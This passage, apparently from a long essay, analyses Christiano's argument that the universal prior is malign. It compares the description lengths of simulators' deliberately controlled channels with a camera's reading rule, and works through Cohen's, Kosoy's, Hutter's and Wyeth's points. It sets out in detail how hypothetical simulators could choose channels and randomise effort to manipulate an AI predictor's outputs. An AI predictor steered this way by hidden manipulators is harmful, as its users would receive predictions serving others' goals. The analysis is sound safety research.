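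Xu estimates that the whole rule takes at most 2 bytes, assuming that the cell takes almost no information to specify and that the program can use whichever large number is easiest to write. That seems low, because the expression 9^9^9 alone has five characters, which take 40 bits at one byte each, or 20 bits in a language with only 16 symbols. As with the 4 bytes for the laws of the Game of Life, the figure is plausible only if much of what the rule needs is built into the language. But even an error of 30 or 40 bits is small next to the 332 bits of an arbitrary address.

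Slow sampling also helps with the objection that simple channels are too fast. The most obvious way to read a cell is to sample it at every step, but simulators could hardly compute Earth's history at one finished bit per step. Xu replies that they can do the whole calculation first, store the answer and broadcast it later at whatever speed the channel requires.

Storage doesn't help if the laws of physics prevent the simulators from setting a cell to an arbitrary value at every step. In that case, Xu says, they will use the simplest channel they can control. If they need a thousand steps to set a cell, the program has to specify an interval of at least a thousand steps, which takes about 10 bits written out, or fewer if some larger number has a shorter expression.

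### Places out of reach and channels already in use

Most of our universe is too far away for humans to affect, because no signal travels faster than light. The same could be true of the simulators' universe, in which case most of the simple ways to read from it would give them no influence. Xu answers this objection with Christiano's point that a camera on Earth isn't simple to locate either.

The reply is right that the relevant length is that of the shortest pointer to a place the simulators control. A program that points to a place they can't reach prints whatever happens there naturally, which will almost certainly disagree with the camera data within a few dozen bits. That rules the program out, so it doesn't matter how many such programs there are or how short they are. The objection could still mean that the simulators need a longer pointer. If they can't reach any landmark with a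 description under 100 bits, they have to use one whose description takes at least 100.

A program that reads a cell from step 0 raises a similar problem, because it has already printed a great deal by the time anyone could control that cell. In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen argued that most simple programs whose universes contain life would start printing long before the life appears, and that a program that waited would need a cumbersome description of how to recognise life. Christiano's simulators therefore ignore every reading rule that has already printed something, and concentrate on rules that start extremely late or wait for a condition that has not yet been met.

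The ordinary program also needs a delay before it starts reading. If it read from the right place on Earth starting at the beginning of time, it would print billions of years of irrelevant bits before the first one from the camera. The camera was switched on at a moment in 2020 that has no special place in the history of the universe. The simulators can wait for a step with a short description before they begin, but the engineer who built the camera had no reason to choose such a moment.

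One commenter objected that it isn't enough for both programs to share this difficulty. Saying where to read accounts for nearly all of the ordinary program's complexity, so the simulator program would gain little if specifying its own channel took as many bits. The argument works only if the simulators' channel takes substantially fewer. Christiano answered that it would, because simulators can use whichever available channel is easiest to specify, while the ordinary program has to read from the camera, wherever that happens to be.

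How much the freedom to choose a place shortens the description depends on which places they can control. If they can control the cell where their universe began, describing the place takes a few bits. If the simplest place they can control takes 150 bits to describe and the camera's location takes 140, the freedom to choose doesn't shorten the description.

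## Turning physical states into bits: a built channel and an ordinary camera

A pointer identifies a place and a time, and a decoding rule converts the physical state there into the 0s and 1s that the program has to print. If simulators have built a channel for this purpose, the rule can be a single instruction. For a camera, the rule has to account for how cameras and computers work.

### One bit in each program

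Suppose one bit of the camera data is a 1 because a certain pixel was bright. Light hit the sensor and freed electrons, a circuit measured the charge and converted it to a binary number, and a computer stored the number on a hard drive as the magnetisation of tiny patches of metal. The ordinary program needs no extra code to produce any of this, since it follows from the laws and the initial conditions. But the reading rule has to follow a spinning disk on a planet that travels around its star at 30 kilometres a second. It has to average the magnetisation over the many atoms in each patch and turn the pattern of patches back into data. Drives also recode the data and add redundant bits to correct errors, so the rule has to undo that too.

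The ordinary program may be able to skip some of this work. When the computer reads the file back, the original bits pass along a wire as high and low voltages. A program that reads the wire doesn't need its own error correction, because the simulated drive has already done it, and the drive's circuits add nothing to the program's length. The program can read the data at whichever stage is shortest to describe. But to read the wire, it still has to find it, follow it through space, separate high voltages from low ones and recognise when each new bit begins.

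Now suppose the inhabitants of a Game of Life universe want to send the same bit. Their computers have worked out that the next bit should be a 1, so a machine built out of cells sends a pattern towards the channel cell, timed so that the cell is alive at the next sampling step. The program reads the cell and prints its value, which is already a 1. The machine may be very complicated, but the program contains no description of it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that printing a cell's value is simpler than printing the opposite value, so the inhabitants should make the cell alive when they want to send a 1.

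A channel that somebody controls can still need a long description. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Humanity could control that output. But the program needs definitions of the Moon, iron, a cubic metre and an hour, and Xu concludes that it would have little weight.

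Most kinds of physics also need more decoding than the Game of Life does. If the basic quantities vary continuously, a program that reads one as a bit must include a threshold that separates 0s from 1s. Simulators can choose a quantity for which zero works as the threshold, so that the program prints a 1 whenever the value is positive. The camera's engineers chose voltages that suited their transistors. A rough threshold would be enough to read those voltages, so this one choice takes only a few bits to describe, but an ordinary computer contains a great many such choices.

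### Christiano's Game of Life example

In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano asked what would follow if our physics were the Game of Life. Earth and its hard drives would then be patterns of cells, and a dataset on old Earth would be an arbitrary-looking scatter of cells moving quickly across the grid. The simplest output rules attach an output to something the program does anyway, such as printing a 0 each time it updates a cell with three live neighbours. Christiano argued that no rule remotely like this could read a file from a hard drive. A program that did so would need a lot of code beyond the code for the universe.

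A later civilisation that knows its physics is the Game of Life can write the same dataset into one particular cell, one bit per time step, through what Christiano calls "an incredibly complex engineering project". Christiano thinks a rule for reading that cell is simpler than a rule for reading an arbitrary set of cells. The most complex of the three is a rule for reading higher-level patterns that have meaning only because of how somebody designed the hard drive, and the file on old Earth needs a rule of this kind. The civilisation can also write the data in many formats at once, so that many different rules would extract it.

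In the toy automaton with 10^60 cells, a million-bit file in one cell needs a single address of at most about 199 bits. If every bit were in an unrelated cell, the program would need a million addresses, or 199 million bits, and it would be far shorter to copy the file into the program and print it. A reading rule is therefore useful only if it describes the layout of the whole file at once. Hard drives have a regular layout, and a wire delivers its bits in order, so the decoding rule for a camera has a fixed length, however long the recording runs.

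Christiano admitted that the example was unrealistic. Our physics is nothing like the Game of Life, and a prior based on Turing machines would be unlikely to favour such a universe. He expected a more realistic example to strengthen the point, but it might also weaken it in one respect. The simulators would need some decoding in a richer physics, which they don't need in the Game of Life because each cell is already a bit.

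### Building for a short description

The camera takes more bits to describe in the underlying physics because its makers never tried to make that description short. They wanted good pictures at a low price, and they didn't know the fundamental laws. Simulators know their laws and can search for the feature that takes the fewest bits to read.

Christiano adds that the camera's makers are a civilisation inside a universe, so a camera is one example of a channel that such a civilisation can control. Later inhabitants of the same universe could build another camera if they found nothing better. The shortest rule for something they control should therefore be no longer than the rule for a typical camera, apart from the effects of coming later. Christiano believed that the simulators win this comparison "by a huge margin and with very little uncertainty". The argument gives good reason to think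 they have an advantage, but it doesn't establish how many bits the advantage is.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explains the same advantage in terms of bridge rules, the reading rules that link a physical theory to one observer's data. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes simulators who simulate an AI system and its surroundings and write what the AI would observe into "the most simple degrees of freedom that they can manage to control", meaning the simplest independent quantities in their physics. Kosoy's example is their universe's counterpart of electron spins, which are fairly easy to describe in terms of basic physics, while a camera's pixels are very complex to describe.

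Kosoy suggests that this might make the simulators' hypothesis 100 bits shorter, which would give it odds of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. The figure is an illustration, and Kosoy doesn't derive it. The 100 bits also cover more than decoding. A hypothesis of ordinary physics has to specify that the data belong to this AI and not to another agent or a clump of dust in outer space. Under the simulators' hypothesis, the simulators' reasons for targeting this AI explain why the data are the AI's. Specifying those reasons also takes bits, and the number depends on how many other targets the simulators might have chosen.

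The essay *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* says that a bridge rule in our universe has to translate something like a quantum wavefunction into the values of pixels on a camera. An AI that acts must also translate its outputs into the signals that move a robot, but a pure predictor does not. According to the essay, bridge rules would probably make a hypothesis considerably longer. It also raises an obvious retort: "how many bits can it really take" to pick out a computer and translate its state into observations?

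### A ledger for the camera

Hutter (2009) gives a partial count in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He adds the length of a theory of the universe to the length of a reading rule, which is a program that extracts the observer's data, and uses a video camera as a stand-in for the observer.

To locate a person, Hutter sorts all the stars that have ever existed by the date they formed. There have been roughly 3 × 10^22, so a star's position in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one of 7 billion people takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

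Hutter calls these penalties tiny, and they are compared with Hutter's guess for the length of the laws. A program for the standard model and gravity might take 20,000 bytes, and the shortest version perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. If the true laws needed that many bits, simulators with much simpler laws would have a large advantage even before counting the bits in the reading rules. But when the laws are equally long, a 111-bit difference between two reading rules gives odds of more than 10^33 to 1 in favor of the shorter rule.

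The 111 bits also exclude the observer's ability to perceive, which Hutter sets aside. For a camera, that ability includes the decoding rule. The count also omits the code that recognises a star in a simulation of particles and fields, which the program needs to sort the stars. The following ledger adds both parts and replaces the person with a recording device.

| Part of the reading rule | Bits | Basis |
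|---|---|---|
| Which star | 75 | Hutter's estimate |
| Which planet | 3 | Hutter's estimate |
| Which device | 33 | assumes 10 billion recording devices |
| When to start | 32 | assumes one particular second in a century |
| Recognising stars, planets and devices | 80 | a guess |
| Turning the device's state into bits | 100 | a guess |
| Total | 323 | |

The last two rows are the least certain. If each took 20 bits, the total would be 183, and if each took 200, it would be 543. The row for recognising things has a rough upper limit, because the program could give coordinates instead. Specifying one cubic centimetre in the observable universe takes about 288 bits, and specifying one second in its history takes another 59. Together these 347 bits are about 200 more than the first four rows combined, so coordinates would be shorter if recognising stars and devices took more than about 200 bits.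 However, a program that used coordinates would also have to specify how the device moves.

No such limit applies to the decoding row, and nobody has published a careful estimate for it. The corresponding entry for a single Game of Life cell is close to zero. In his 2016 post, Christiano gave no number for the camera. He described a natural description of the camera data as much less complex than existing compression algorithms, but still complex enough to leave room for improvement. Cohen accepted this step, though he disputed most of the later ones.

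### Finding the data by their use

The ledger lists the bits needed to locate the camera as an arbitrary object, but someone is using this camera's data to make important predictions. The phrase "data that someone is using to predict" is short, and if a program could also express it briefly, several rows would need fewer bits.

Wyeth considers a version of this in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Simulators want to influence decision makers, so they look only at planets with life, and their hypothesis can omit most of the bits needed to locate the planet. The ordinary program might omit them too, since an inhabited planet may be simpler to describe than an arbitrary one. But it would still need some bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain.

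The saving depends on how long the definition is. Suppose a million planets have technology like ours. Picking one of them takes 20 bits instead of the 78 for the star and the planet, so the program is shorter only if it can define a technological planet in fewer than 58 bits. If only a thousand devices on the planet supply data for important predictions, picking the device takes 10 bits instead of 33, which leaves another 23 bits for defining an important prediction.

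Wyeth argues that the extra description can't be much longer than the description of the physics of the simulators' universe. Intelligent life fills that universe, so given its physics, the concept of intelligence should take few additional bits, and that concept makes the predictor's planet easy to find. This would put a useful limit on the simulators' advantage, but the step from plentiful intelligent life to a short description of intelligence is doubtful. The ordinary program needs a test that recognises intelligence in a different physics, where bodies and computers are made of different things, and the many examples of intelligence don't supply that test by themselves.

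A good enough test for whether a physical system is calculating a prediction from some data would also handle the decoding, because a program running the test has to work out which of the system's states represent 0 and which represent 1. We could then remove the decoding row from the ledger, but we would have to add the test, which could easily be longer.

Cohen proposed a program of roughly this type, which searches through possible universes for data that matter to important decision makers and prints what it finds. Christiano found it implausible that this search could be simpler than every rule simulators could exploit, such as printing the string that appears most often or reading the highest-energy experiments. He expected to find, for any feature Cohen's program looked for, a simpler one that a civilisation could produce on purpose.

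Cohen wasn't convinced that the difference was large. A program that looks for deliberate signals also has to turn the physical form of a signal into a string of bits, and it may find several signals and have to combine them or decide which one takes precedence. Cohen also noted that a narrower category can have a shorter description than a broader one. "Prime numbers" is probably simpler to specify than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime belongs to the second group. So a search for important predictions isn't necessarily more complex than a search for striking objects in general.

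Cohen's "very preliminary" view was that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the search for deliberate signals is 8 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are 256 to 1, which would be more than cancelled if only one civilisation in a thousand adopted the strategy. If it is 15 bits shorter, the odds are about 33,000 to 1 and would still favour it after the same adjustment. These figures are intuitions, because neither Cohen nor Christiano wrote either search as a program.

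### Christiano's challenge

Christiano challenged Cohen to name any plausible rule that outputs the bits a camera records, and offered to describe a simpler rule that outputs bits controlled by a sophisticated civilisation.

The challenge is easy to meet for a rule that gives the camera's coordinates. Those coordinates are long numbers with no pattern, and Christiano can replace them with round numbers for a place and time that a civilisation could later control. The same replacement works for a rule that numbers stars or devices.

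Christiano suggested a harder case in which a program runs the universe, tries short reading rules one after another, and keeps the first whose output has a certain property. The program doesn't contain the code for the camera's reading rule, because it finds that rule by searching. But simulators can write data with the required property into a single cell, and the search will try the rule for reading that cell before it reaches a rule as complicated as the one for reading a hard drive. The program could avoid this by searching only the universe's early history, but it would need extra bits to specify when to stop.

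A better candidate for Cohen would be a rule that reads the input of the first important prediction made with the universal prior. If the camera's predictor makes that prediction, the rule needs no list of devices. Christiano could answer with a pointer to the first long row of live cells, since such a row takes far fewer bits to define than an important prediction does. This works as long as nature hasn't produced such a row earlier.

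These cases support Christiano's claim about the length of the reading rule. Cohen responded that a simpler rule isn't enough, because the simulators must still choose to send this particular camera's data.

### What the camera has in its favour

Christiano called the camera's two advantages, its early date and its less crowded world, "tiny potatoes", but conceded that they make the argument subtler and add some uncertainty.

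Being early helps an object most under rules that select the first object of some kind. A camera built in 2020 gains little from such rules because many cameras and computers came before it. A first-occurrence pointer gives the simulators the full benefit, however late they send their signal.

For the crowded world, Christiano compares shares instead of numbers. He tentatively concludes that the simulators have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger share of their universe to manipulation than the predictor's universe devotes to cameras, and do so for a much larger share of history. For example, a 10-gram camera sensor makes up about 10^−55 of the roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter in the observable universe, which corresponds to 183 bits. A year of recording is one part in 14 billion of the universe's history so far, or another 34 bits. Simulators who give a millionth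 of their universe to the channel for half of its history need 20 bits for the share of matter and 1 bit for the share of time.

With these numbers, the camera's early date would have to save about 196 bits to close the gap. But the comparison holds only if the simulators use a lot of space or a place with a short description. A single cell out of 10^60, at an arbitrary address, is a smaller fraction of its universe than the sensor is of ours.

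## How simulators can use a channel nobody has told them about

A channel with a short description helps the simulators only in programs whose reading rule takes bits from it, and they can't observe which programs those are. A reading rule copies bits out of a universe without changing anything inside it, so the inhabitants see the same world whether the program prints the first cell, some other cell or nothing. A signal built into the world could reveal the reading rule, but it would take extra code, and Christiano's 2016 post calls such signals unproductive, so the simulators have to guess the rule.

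### From physics to a list of channels

Christiano starts from a civilisation that fully understands its laws and initial conditions, which he thinks human physics is likely to achieve in the next billion years. The simulators then proceed in four steps:

1. They look for the shortest description of their universe in many formal languages, such as Turing machines, cellular automata and pointer machines (which compute by redirecting links between nodes). They concentrate on the languages in which it is short, because a prior based on those languages gives their universe the most weight.
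2. In each of these languages, they suppose that somebody wants to extract a string of bits from their universe. They list the ways of doing so and rank them by length.
3. They cross out the rules they can't exploit, such as those that have already printed something or that read from a place out of reach.
4. They write their data to as many of the remaining channels as they can afford, starting with those that combine a short rule with easy control.

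They can't work out from their science which language is right, since very different kinds of program can produce the same physics. They also never find out whether a message got through, so they keep sending indefinitely.

Christiano suggests several candidates for the list. The simulators could arrange star-sized clumps of matter in the pattern of the data, send the bits to infinity at energies that never occur naturally, or control how matter is distributed when their universe breaks apart. They might also recognise that the value of a field at a particular location corresponds to a key cell in the machine that runs their world. The simplest of these sites could be small, leaving most of the universe free for other uses.

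Some channels conflict. Suppose rule A reads a cell at every step and rule B reads the same cell only at even steps. At step 2, the cell would have to hold the second bit of the data for rule A but the first bit for rule B. The 2016 post suggests choosing a channel at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If rule A takes 20 bits to describe and rule B takes 21, the simulators choose A two times out of three, and the weight they cover is on average five-sixths of A's. Always choosing A would cover all of A's weight. Christiano later agreed that a civilisation that understands its situation really well does better by concentrating on the best set of channels.

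### How many bits the guess takes

The number of bits the guess takes depends on the total weight of the reading rules that the simulators cover:

> bits for the channel = −log₂(sum of 2^−length(r) over every reading rule r that prints the data)

This is the same sum that gave the saving from copies, extended to rules of different kinds. It replaces the term for the channel's reading rule in the formula for L(simulator), so we shouldn't add another term for guessing. A wrong guess wastes the simulators' effort, but it doesn't affect the programs for which their guess was right.

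Covering 1,024 equally long rules instead of one saves 10 bits, but writing to many channels helps less when one rule is much shorter than the rest. If one rule takes 20 bits and 1,024 others take 30 bits each, covering all of them lowers the total only from 20 bits to 19.

### Cohen's write-only tape

Cohen argued that the simulators can't learn anything by ranking the channels, and described a formal machine to show why. The machine has a read-only input tape filled with coin flips, some work tapes that it can read and rewrite, and a write-only output tape. The simulated universe exists on the work tapes. A table specifies what the machine does for each combination of its internal state and the symbols it is reading: what it writes on the work tapes, how it moves the heads, which state it enters next and what it does with the output tape.

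The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on it can affect the simulated universe. Even if the output were an exact copy of a work tape, no inhabitant could find out. Cohen's prior also gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, so two machines that run the same universe and differ only in their output instructions are equally probable.

In Cohen's example, the machine has ten states and reads one input tape and two work tapes, each with two symbols. That makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, each with its own output instruction. Every instruction has three options: write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The number of possible output tables is

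> 3^80 ≈ 1.5 × 10^38, and log₂(3^80) ≈ 127 bits

Cohen argues that simulators who know everything else about the machine, however intelligent they are, can do no better than treat all 3^80 tables as equally likely. If they work out that state 7 is responsible for the large-scale organisation of their world, they still have no reason to think the machine does most of its writing in state 7, because the output instructions are independent of the rest. Cohen thinks building a beacon at a conspicuous place is the same mistake.

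Cohen added that a simple place is the worst one for the simulators to choose. They can affect the predictor only if their machine has a large share of the weight after the predictor has seen the data, which means it should be one of the simplest machines that print those data. A simple region of their world couldn't be the source, because a much simpler machine could have printed the same bits. The output would have to reflect the most complex features of their civilisation, and controlling those would take a lot of resources.

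This last argument works for a region the simulators leave alone, but once they write camera data into a simple region, its contents are no longer simple, and a machine without simulators couldn't print them by reading a similar place. Cohen also considered a machine that had been printing matching bits all along, which Christiano thought much less likely than one that hadn't yet started. Simulators in Cohen's version might conclude that somebody is running their world because its output has been accurate, and that a false prediction would end it. Christiano answered that nobody runs these programs and the predictor only reasons about them, so a false prediction couldn't end a run.

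### Reading a place takes extra states

Christiano's main reply was that none of Cohen's 3^80 tables reads a camera either. An output instruction in this machine applies wherever the machine encounters the right combination of state and symbols. To read one particular object, the machine needs more states to find the object and follow it. Each new state adds eight rows to the table, and each row takes roughly ten bits.

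We should therefore compare all the ways of adding an output to a given physics, including those that need extra states. Most of them print garbage. A tiny fraction print what some camera records, and another tiny fraction print something that a civilisation can control. Christiano supposed, arbitrarily, that 2^−1000 of all output rules read a certain camera on old Earth, and that perhaps 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe. With these numbers, both fractions are tiny but the simulators would still have a 400-bit advantage, so a low chance of guessing the channel correctly isn't enough to refute the argument.

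Extra states also give a reason to prefer some places to others, because a machine needs fewer of them to find the start of a work tape than to find an arbitrary spot. Cohen wrote that controlling a few simple regions is no more likely to affect the output than controlling anything else. Christiano called this "obviously wrong", because more machines read from a simple region, such as the start of the tape, than from a complicated one. Cohen's claim is right for a fixed set of states and a uniform choice of output instructions, since those instructions don't pick out places, but it fails when machines of different sizes are included.

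The 127 bits also depend on how Cohen writes the table. Most combinations of state and symbols come up constantly while the machine runs the universe. If the instruction for any of these combinations writes to the output tape, the machine prints many bits long before life appears. The simulators can use the table only if none of the common combinations write to the output tape and some rare ones do. Christiano's high-energy experiments would exploit such a table by driving the machine into a condition that never occurs in nature.

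Suppose that 78 of the 80 combinations are common. Each is silent in a third of all tables, so specifying that all 78 are silent takes 78 × log₂(3) ≈ 124 bits. Another 3 bits specify that one rare combination writes a 0 and the other a 1, for a total of 127. In a language where programs print nothing unless instructed to, the silence needs no code, and naming the two rare combinations takes log₂(80 × 79) ≈ 13 bits. A ten-state machine may have no rare combinations, and then the simulators also need a rule with extra states. But even the full 127 bits are fewer than the 323 in the rough ledger for a camera.

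### One civilisation in many programs

Cohen imagined the simulators trying to guess which machine they live in. Christiano answered that they live in infinitely many. Every program that runs their physics contains them, whatever its reading rule, and any decision they make changes the output of every program that reads the places it affects. They only need some of these programs to print the data.

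Cohen replied that the two descriptions are equivalent. The inhabitants can ask which machine is theirs, use the same prior to answer, and arrive at the same probabilities. Cohen is right, because a one-in-a-million chance of being in a program that reads the chosen channel is the same number as a millionth of the weight. In a comparison of program lengths, a factor of a million is only about 20 bits.

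Cohen's reasoning does identify a case in which the simulators gain nothing. Suppose every reading rule, including the one for a certain camera, has the same weight, and the simulators can write to only one channel. Given the same physics, the programs that read their channel have the same weight as the programs that read the camera. To gain an advantage, the simulators must write to many channels or find one with a shorter reading rule than the camera's.

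Cohen also appealed to a theorem of information theory. If the simulators guess the reading rule at random, the expected logarithm of the probability they give to the true rule is at most minus the entropy of the possible rules, which measures in bits how uncertain the rule is. Christiano accepted the theorem but didn't see how it contradicted the argument. The theorem limits an average over all rules, but the simulators need only a good share of the weight. Suppose one controllable rule has a probability of 1/1,000 and the rest is spread evenly over 2^200 others. The entropy is about 200 bits, but simulators who always use the likely rule need only about 10. The two numbers agree if all rules are equally likely, as in Cohen's machine.

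### Swapping 0 and 1

For every machine in Cohen's prior, an equally probable machine writes a 0 wherever the first writes a 1, and vice versa. Cohen asked Christiano whether all actions would therefore have the same expected value for simulators who want only the next output bit to be a 1.

Christiano agreed that under this prior nobody can raise the share of outputs that begin with a 1, or change any other property that reverses when you swap 0 and 1. But the predictor has already seen a string x, and the simulators instead want the programs that print x followed by a 1 to outweigh those that print x followed by a 0.

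Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the simulators want the predictor to expect a 1 next. They send 01101 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that decodes the frequencies as intended prints 01101. One that swaps the two symbols prints 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so the predictor has already ruled it out. Swapping the symbols cannot change only the last bit, so although the ambiguity halves the weight of the simulators' programs, it does not make their message less precise.

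A rule for reading the camera has the same ambiguity, because it could read a high voltage as either a 0 or a 1. Christiano therefore argued that the ambiguity halves the weight on both sides and leaves the odds unchanged. Simulators could even recover the lost bit by sending the data on one channel and a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped on another equally simple channel. In languages where swapping the values takes extra code, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* assumes for the Game of Life, the direct reading is the better guess and the simulators lose less than a bit.

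### What Cohen conceded and what he maintained

Cohen accepted that some reading rules need fewer extra states than others. He also withdrew the claim that the simulators know nothing about the output. They can expect the output to have a fairly short description given their world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output becomes more likely to contain that string or a simple variation of it.

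This concession lets the simulators rank places to write the string. If writing it in one place raises its chance of appearing, writing it where more short programs will read it should raise the chance further. But the simulators need more than Cohen granted, because the output has to begin with the data, not just contain the string somewhere.

Cohen maintained that the simulators' influence would be "extremely limited and imprecise", however intelligent they were. With so little influence, they might concentrate on imitating a few worlds, probably not including ours. In later estimates, Cohen still counted a substantial number of bits against the simulators for guessing a usable channel.

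Cohen's broader complaint was that Christiano's story repeatedly replaces sensible behaviour with luck. The simulators guess wildly at the output, then devote resources to it based on a coin flip, and each time Christiano adds only a few bits. Cohen thought that by the end their goals and intelligence explained very little of what they did. This complaint is weaker than it looks when applied to the choice of channel, because simulators who want influence have a reason to use the most heavily weighted channels they can control. It is a stronger objection to the assumption that they try at all.

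### Trying only some of the time

A civilisation might care about other universes but have better uses for most of its resources. Christiano suggested that it could act on this concern with a probability of only 1 percent. This adds log₂(100) ≈ 7 bits to the simulator program and cuts the resources the civilisation expects to use by a factor of 100.

Cohen objected that randomising reduces the benefit along with the expense. If a pair of shoes costs $100 and that is too much, buying them with a probability of 1 percent brings the expected price down to $1, but it also leaves only a 1 percent chance of getting the shoes. Christiano replied that the simulators' influence isn't proportional to their weight. Suppose their program starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 over the ordinary program:

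| Probability of acting | Bits added | Odds for the simulator program | Its share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |

Halving the effort reduces the simulators' share of the weight by only a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the full project would use resources worth exactly as much to the simulators as complete control of the prediction. They would gain nothing by acting for certain. If they acted with a probability of 3 percent, they would have odds of 30 to 1 and about 97 percent of the weight, while using on average 3 percent of the resources.

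For simulators, a coin flip between acting and doing nothing can be worth more than either policy alone, because the predictor's prior includes both results of the flip. In the branches where the simulators do nothing, the output doesn't match the data, so the predictor discards those branches. The branches where they act keep their weight, and once the predictor has seen the data, they compete only with the ordinary program. A coin flip between two purchases has no such advantage, because each flip settles only one purchase.

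The method works only if the simulators' program starts with a large lead. If the two programs start with equal weight, acting 1 percent of the time lowers the simulators' share from 50 percent to about 1 percent, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is nearly exact. Christiano noted that the calculation could also fail if other civilisations are trying to control the same prediction. Without such rivals, if the simulators' program leads by X bits, the ordinary program wins only if the simulators act with a probability well below 2^−X.

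Xu has simulators deal with rivals by randomising whether they act. If the simulators in 100 universes have equal influence and different goals, those in each universe could act with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that simulators in exactly one universe act is about 37 percent, and they would face no competition. But this works only if the draw has the same result in every branch of a universe, for example because it comes from the digits of a fixed calculation. If each universe used its own random bits, all 100 would have branches where the simulators act, and these branches would compete with one another, each universe's having only a hundredth of its original weight.

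Cohen also doubted that reasonable agents behave this way. A sensible person choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't flip a coin and then act as if the gamble were sure to pay 1. Gambling can make sense when an agent can learn from the results, but the simulators never learn which reading rule applies. An agent that cares 1 percent about some goal also doesn't usually spend 1 percent of its time pursuing only that goal.

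Christiano replied that randomising is just one possible strategy. Simulators who want influence will choose it only if they find nothing better, so its result is a lower limit on what they can achieve. This answers the objection for simulators who already want influence, but it doesn't establish how many civilisations do.

This could take a lot of work, because the simulators have to study many other universes before they know what to send. Xu considers the objection that they would rather use the computing power for things they value directly. However, they only have to do most of the calculation once, and can then use it for many predictions. Another commenter argued that competition would leave each civilisation with too little influence to justify the work. Christiano answered that if few civilisations try, each can gain a lot of influence, and if competition has made that influence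 small, manipulators already dominate the prior.

Christiano said his main uncertainty about the wider argument was the simulators' motivation. The predictor only reasons about the simulators, so their choice helps them only if the predictor's conclusions match what they would actually choose. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists among the obstacles that the inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and Wyeth suspects that caring about this may be a philosophical mistake. If one civilisation in a million cares enough to act, the simulator program is effectively 20 bits longer. If none does, no civilisation will deliberately make the program print the data, however short its reading rule is.

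## The cost of choosing whose data to send

A civilisation that wants to influence predictors and controls a channel with a short reading rule must still choose what data to send. The program that simulates its universe and reads the channel keeps its weight only if it prints exactly what the predictor has seen. Other predictors have seen different data, and sending that data does not help the program match this predictor's camera data.

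Suppose the simulators find M strings equally worth sending and choose among them at random. The camera data then get 1/M of the program's weight, which adds

> log₂(M) bits

to its effective length. That is 10 bits for a thousand strings and 50 bits for a quadrillion. If the simulators divide their effort unevenly and give the camera data a share s, the charge is −log₂(s).

Using several channels doesn't avoid the extra bits needed to choose whose data to send. Repeating one string on 1,024 equally simple channels would shorten its description by 10 bits. Simulators who write a different string on each channel lose that reduction, so each of the 1,024 strings again needs 10 extra bits.

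M is the number of predictors' data streams, not the number of recordings a camera might have made. Chance in the true physics makes many recordings possible, but both programs need the same number of bits to account for it.

### Does the camera's cost cancel?

In the discussion of his essay *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen argued that Christiano left out many bits when he compared the rule for reading a channel with the rule for reading a camera. Simulators who send a mixture of many strings affect this predictor only to the extent that the mixture includes this camera's data. Cohen concluded that the simulators also have to single out the camera, so the bits needed to do that count on both sides and cancel.

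Let C be the length of the ordinary program, and let S be the number of bits the simulator program needs for everything except the choice of string. Suppose the simulators sent each string in proportion to its weight in the universal prior. The camera data would get a share of about 2^−C, so the simulator program would effectively take S + C bits. It would be longer than the ordinary program however short the channel's reading rule was.

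To do better, the simulators have to leave out strings that don't matter to them. If the strings that matter hold a fraction 2^−A of the prior's weight, leaving out the rest saves A bits:

> L(simulator) = S + C − A, so D = A − S

The length of the ordinary program no longer appears in the comparison, and the simulators have the advantage only if A is larger than S. Cohen thought that a program that searches directly for important predictions could make the same saving.

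Christiano replied that the relevant number is just the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. They find the camera by searching a simulated world for predictors whose forecasts affect important decisions, and they copy the data those predictors receive. They may have to work out where a file is on a hard drive and how to decode it, but they do this while the program runs, so only their choice among the predictions they want to influence adds to the program's length.

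The two calculations give the same number of bits for choosing a string. If M strings matter and each has an ordinary program of C bits, their total weight is M × 2^−C. Then A = C − log₂(M), so the choice takes C − A = log₂(M) bits. With C = 1,000 and M = 2^50, A is 950 and the choice takes 50 bits. Christiano thought it was tricky to calculate this "rather small" number as the difference between two giant ones. In this example, a 5 percent error in either C or A would be about as large as the answer.

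### Concentrating on fewer predictions

Simulators could shorten the description by sending only one string, but Cohen pointed out that it probably wouldn't be ours. Suppose 128 predictions matter equally. A civilisation that picks one of them adds nothing more to the description length, but the chance that it picks the camera's is less than 1 percent. If many civilisations pick independently, about one in 128 picks the camera's, so the combined weight of the programs that do is 7 bits lower than if all of them did.

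Simulators in a universe like ours might focus on predictors in similar universes. Cohen argued that this saves no bits overall, because the program needs as many extra bits to specify that its universe is like ours as it saves through that focus.

Christiano largely agreed. If the simulators are ahead even when they cover every important prediction, they control all of them, but if they are well behind, they can take over only a few. For example, simulators who are 10 bits behind would have to concentrate on fewer than one prediction in a thousand to get ahead, so a typical predictor would be at little risk.

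This matters for Vlad Mikulik's 2018 version of the argument. Its premise is that, for some strings, specifying a reasoner who decides to predict the string takes fewer bits than specifying the string's intended source. Programs containing such reasoners then dominate the prior for those strings. If a string's ordinary program is very long, a program containing a reasoner with suitable goals could also be long and still be shorter. Mikulik found it plausible that some strings are like this but doubted that most are. The premise could therefore hold for some strings but not for the camera data.

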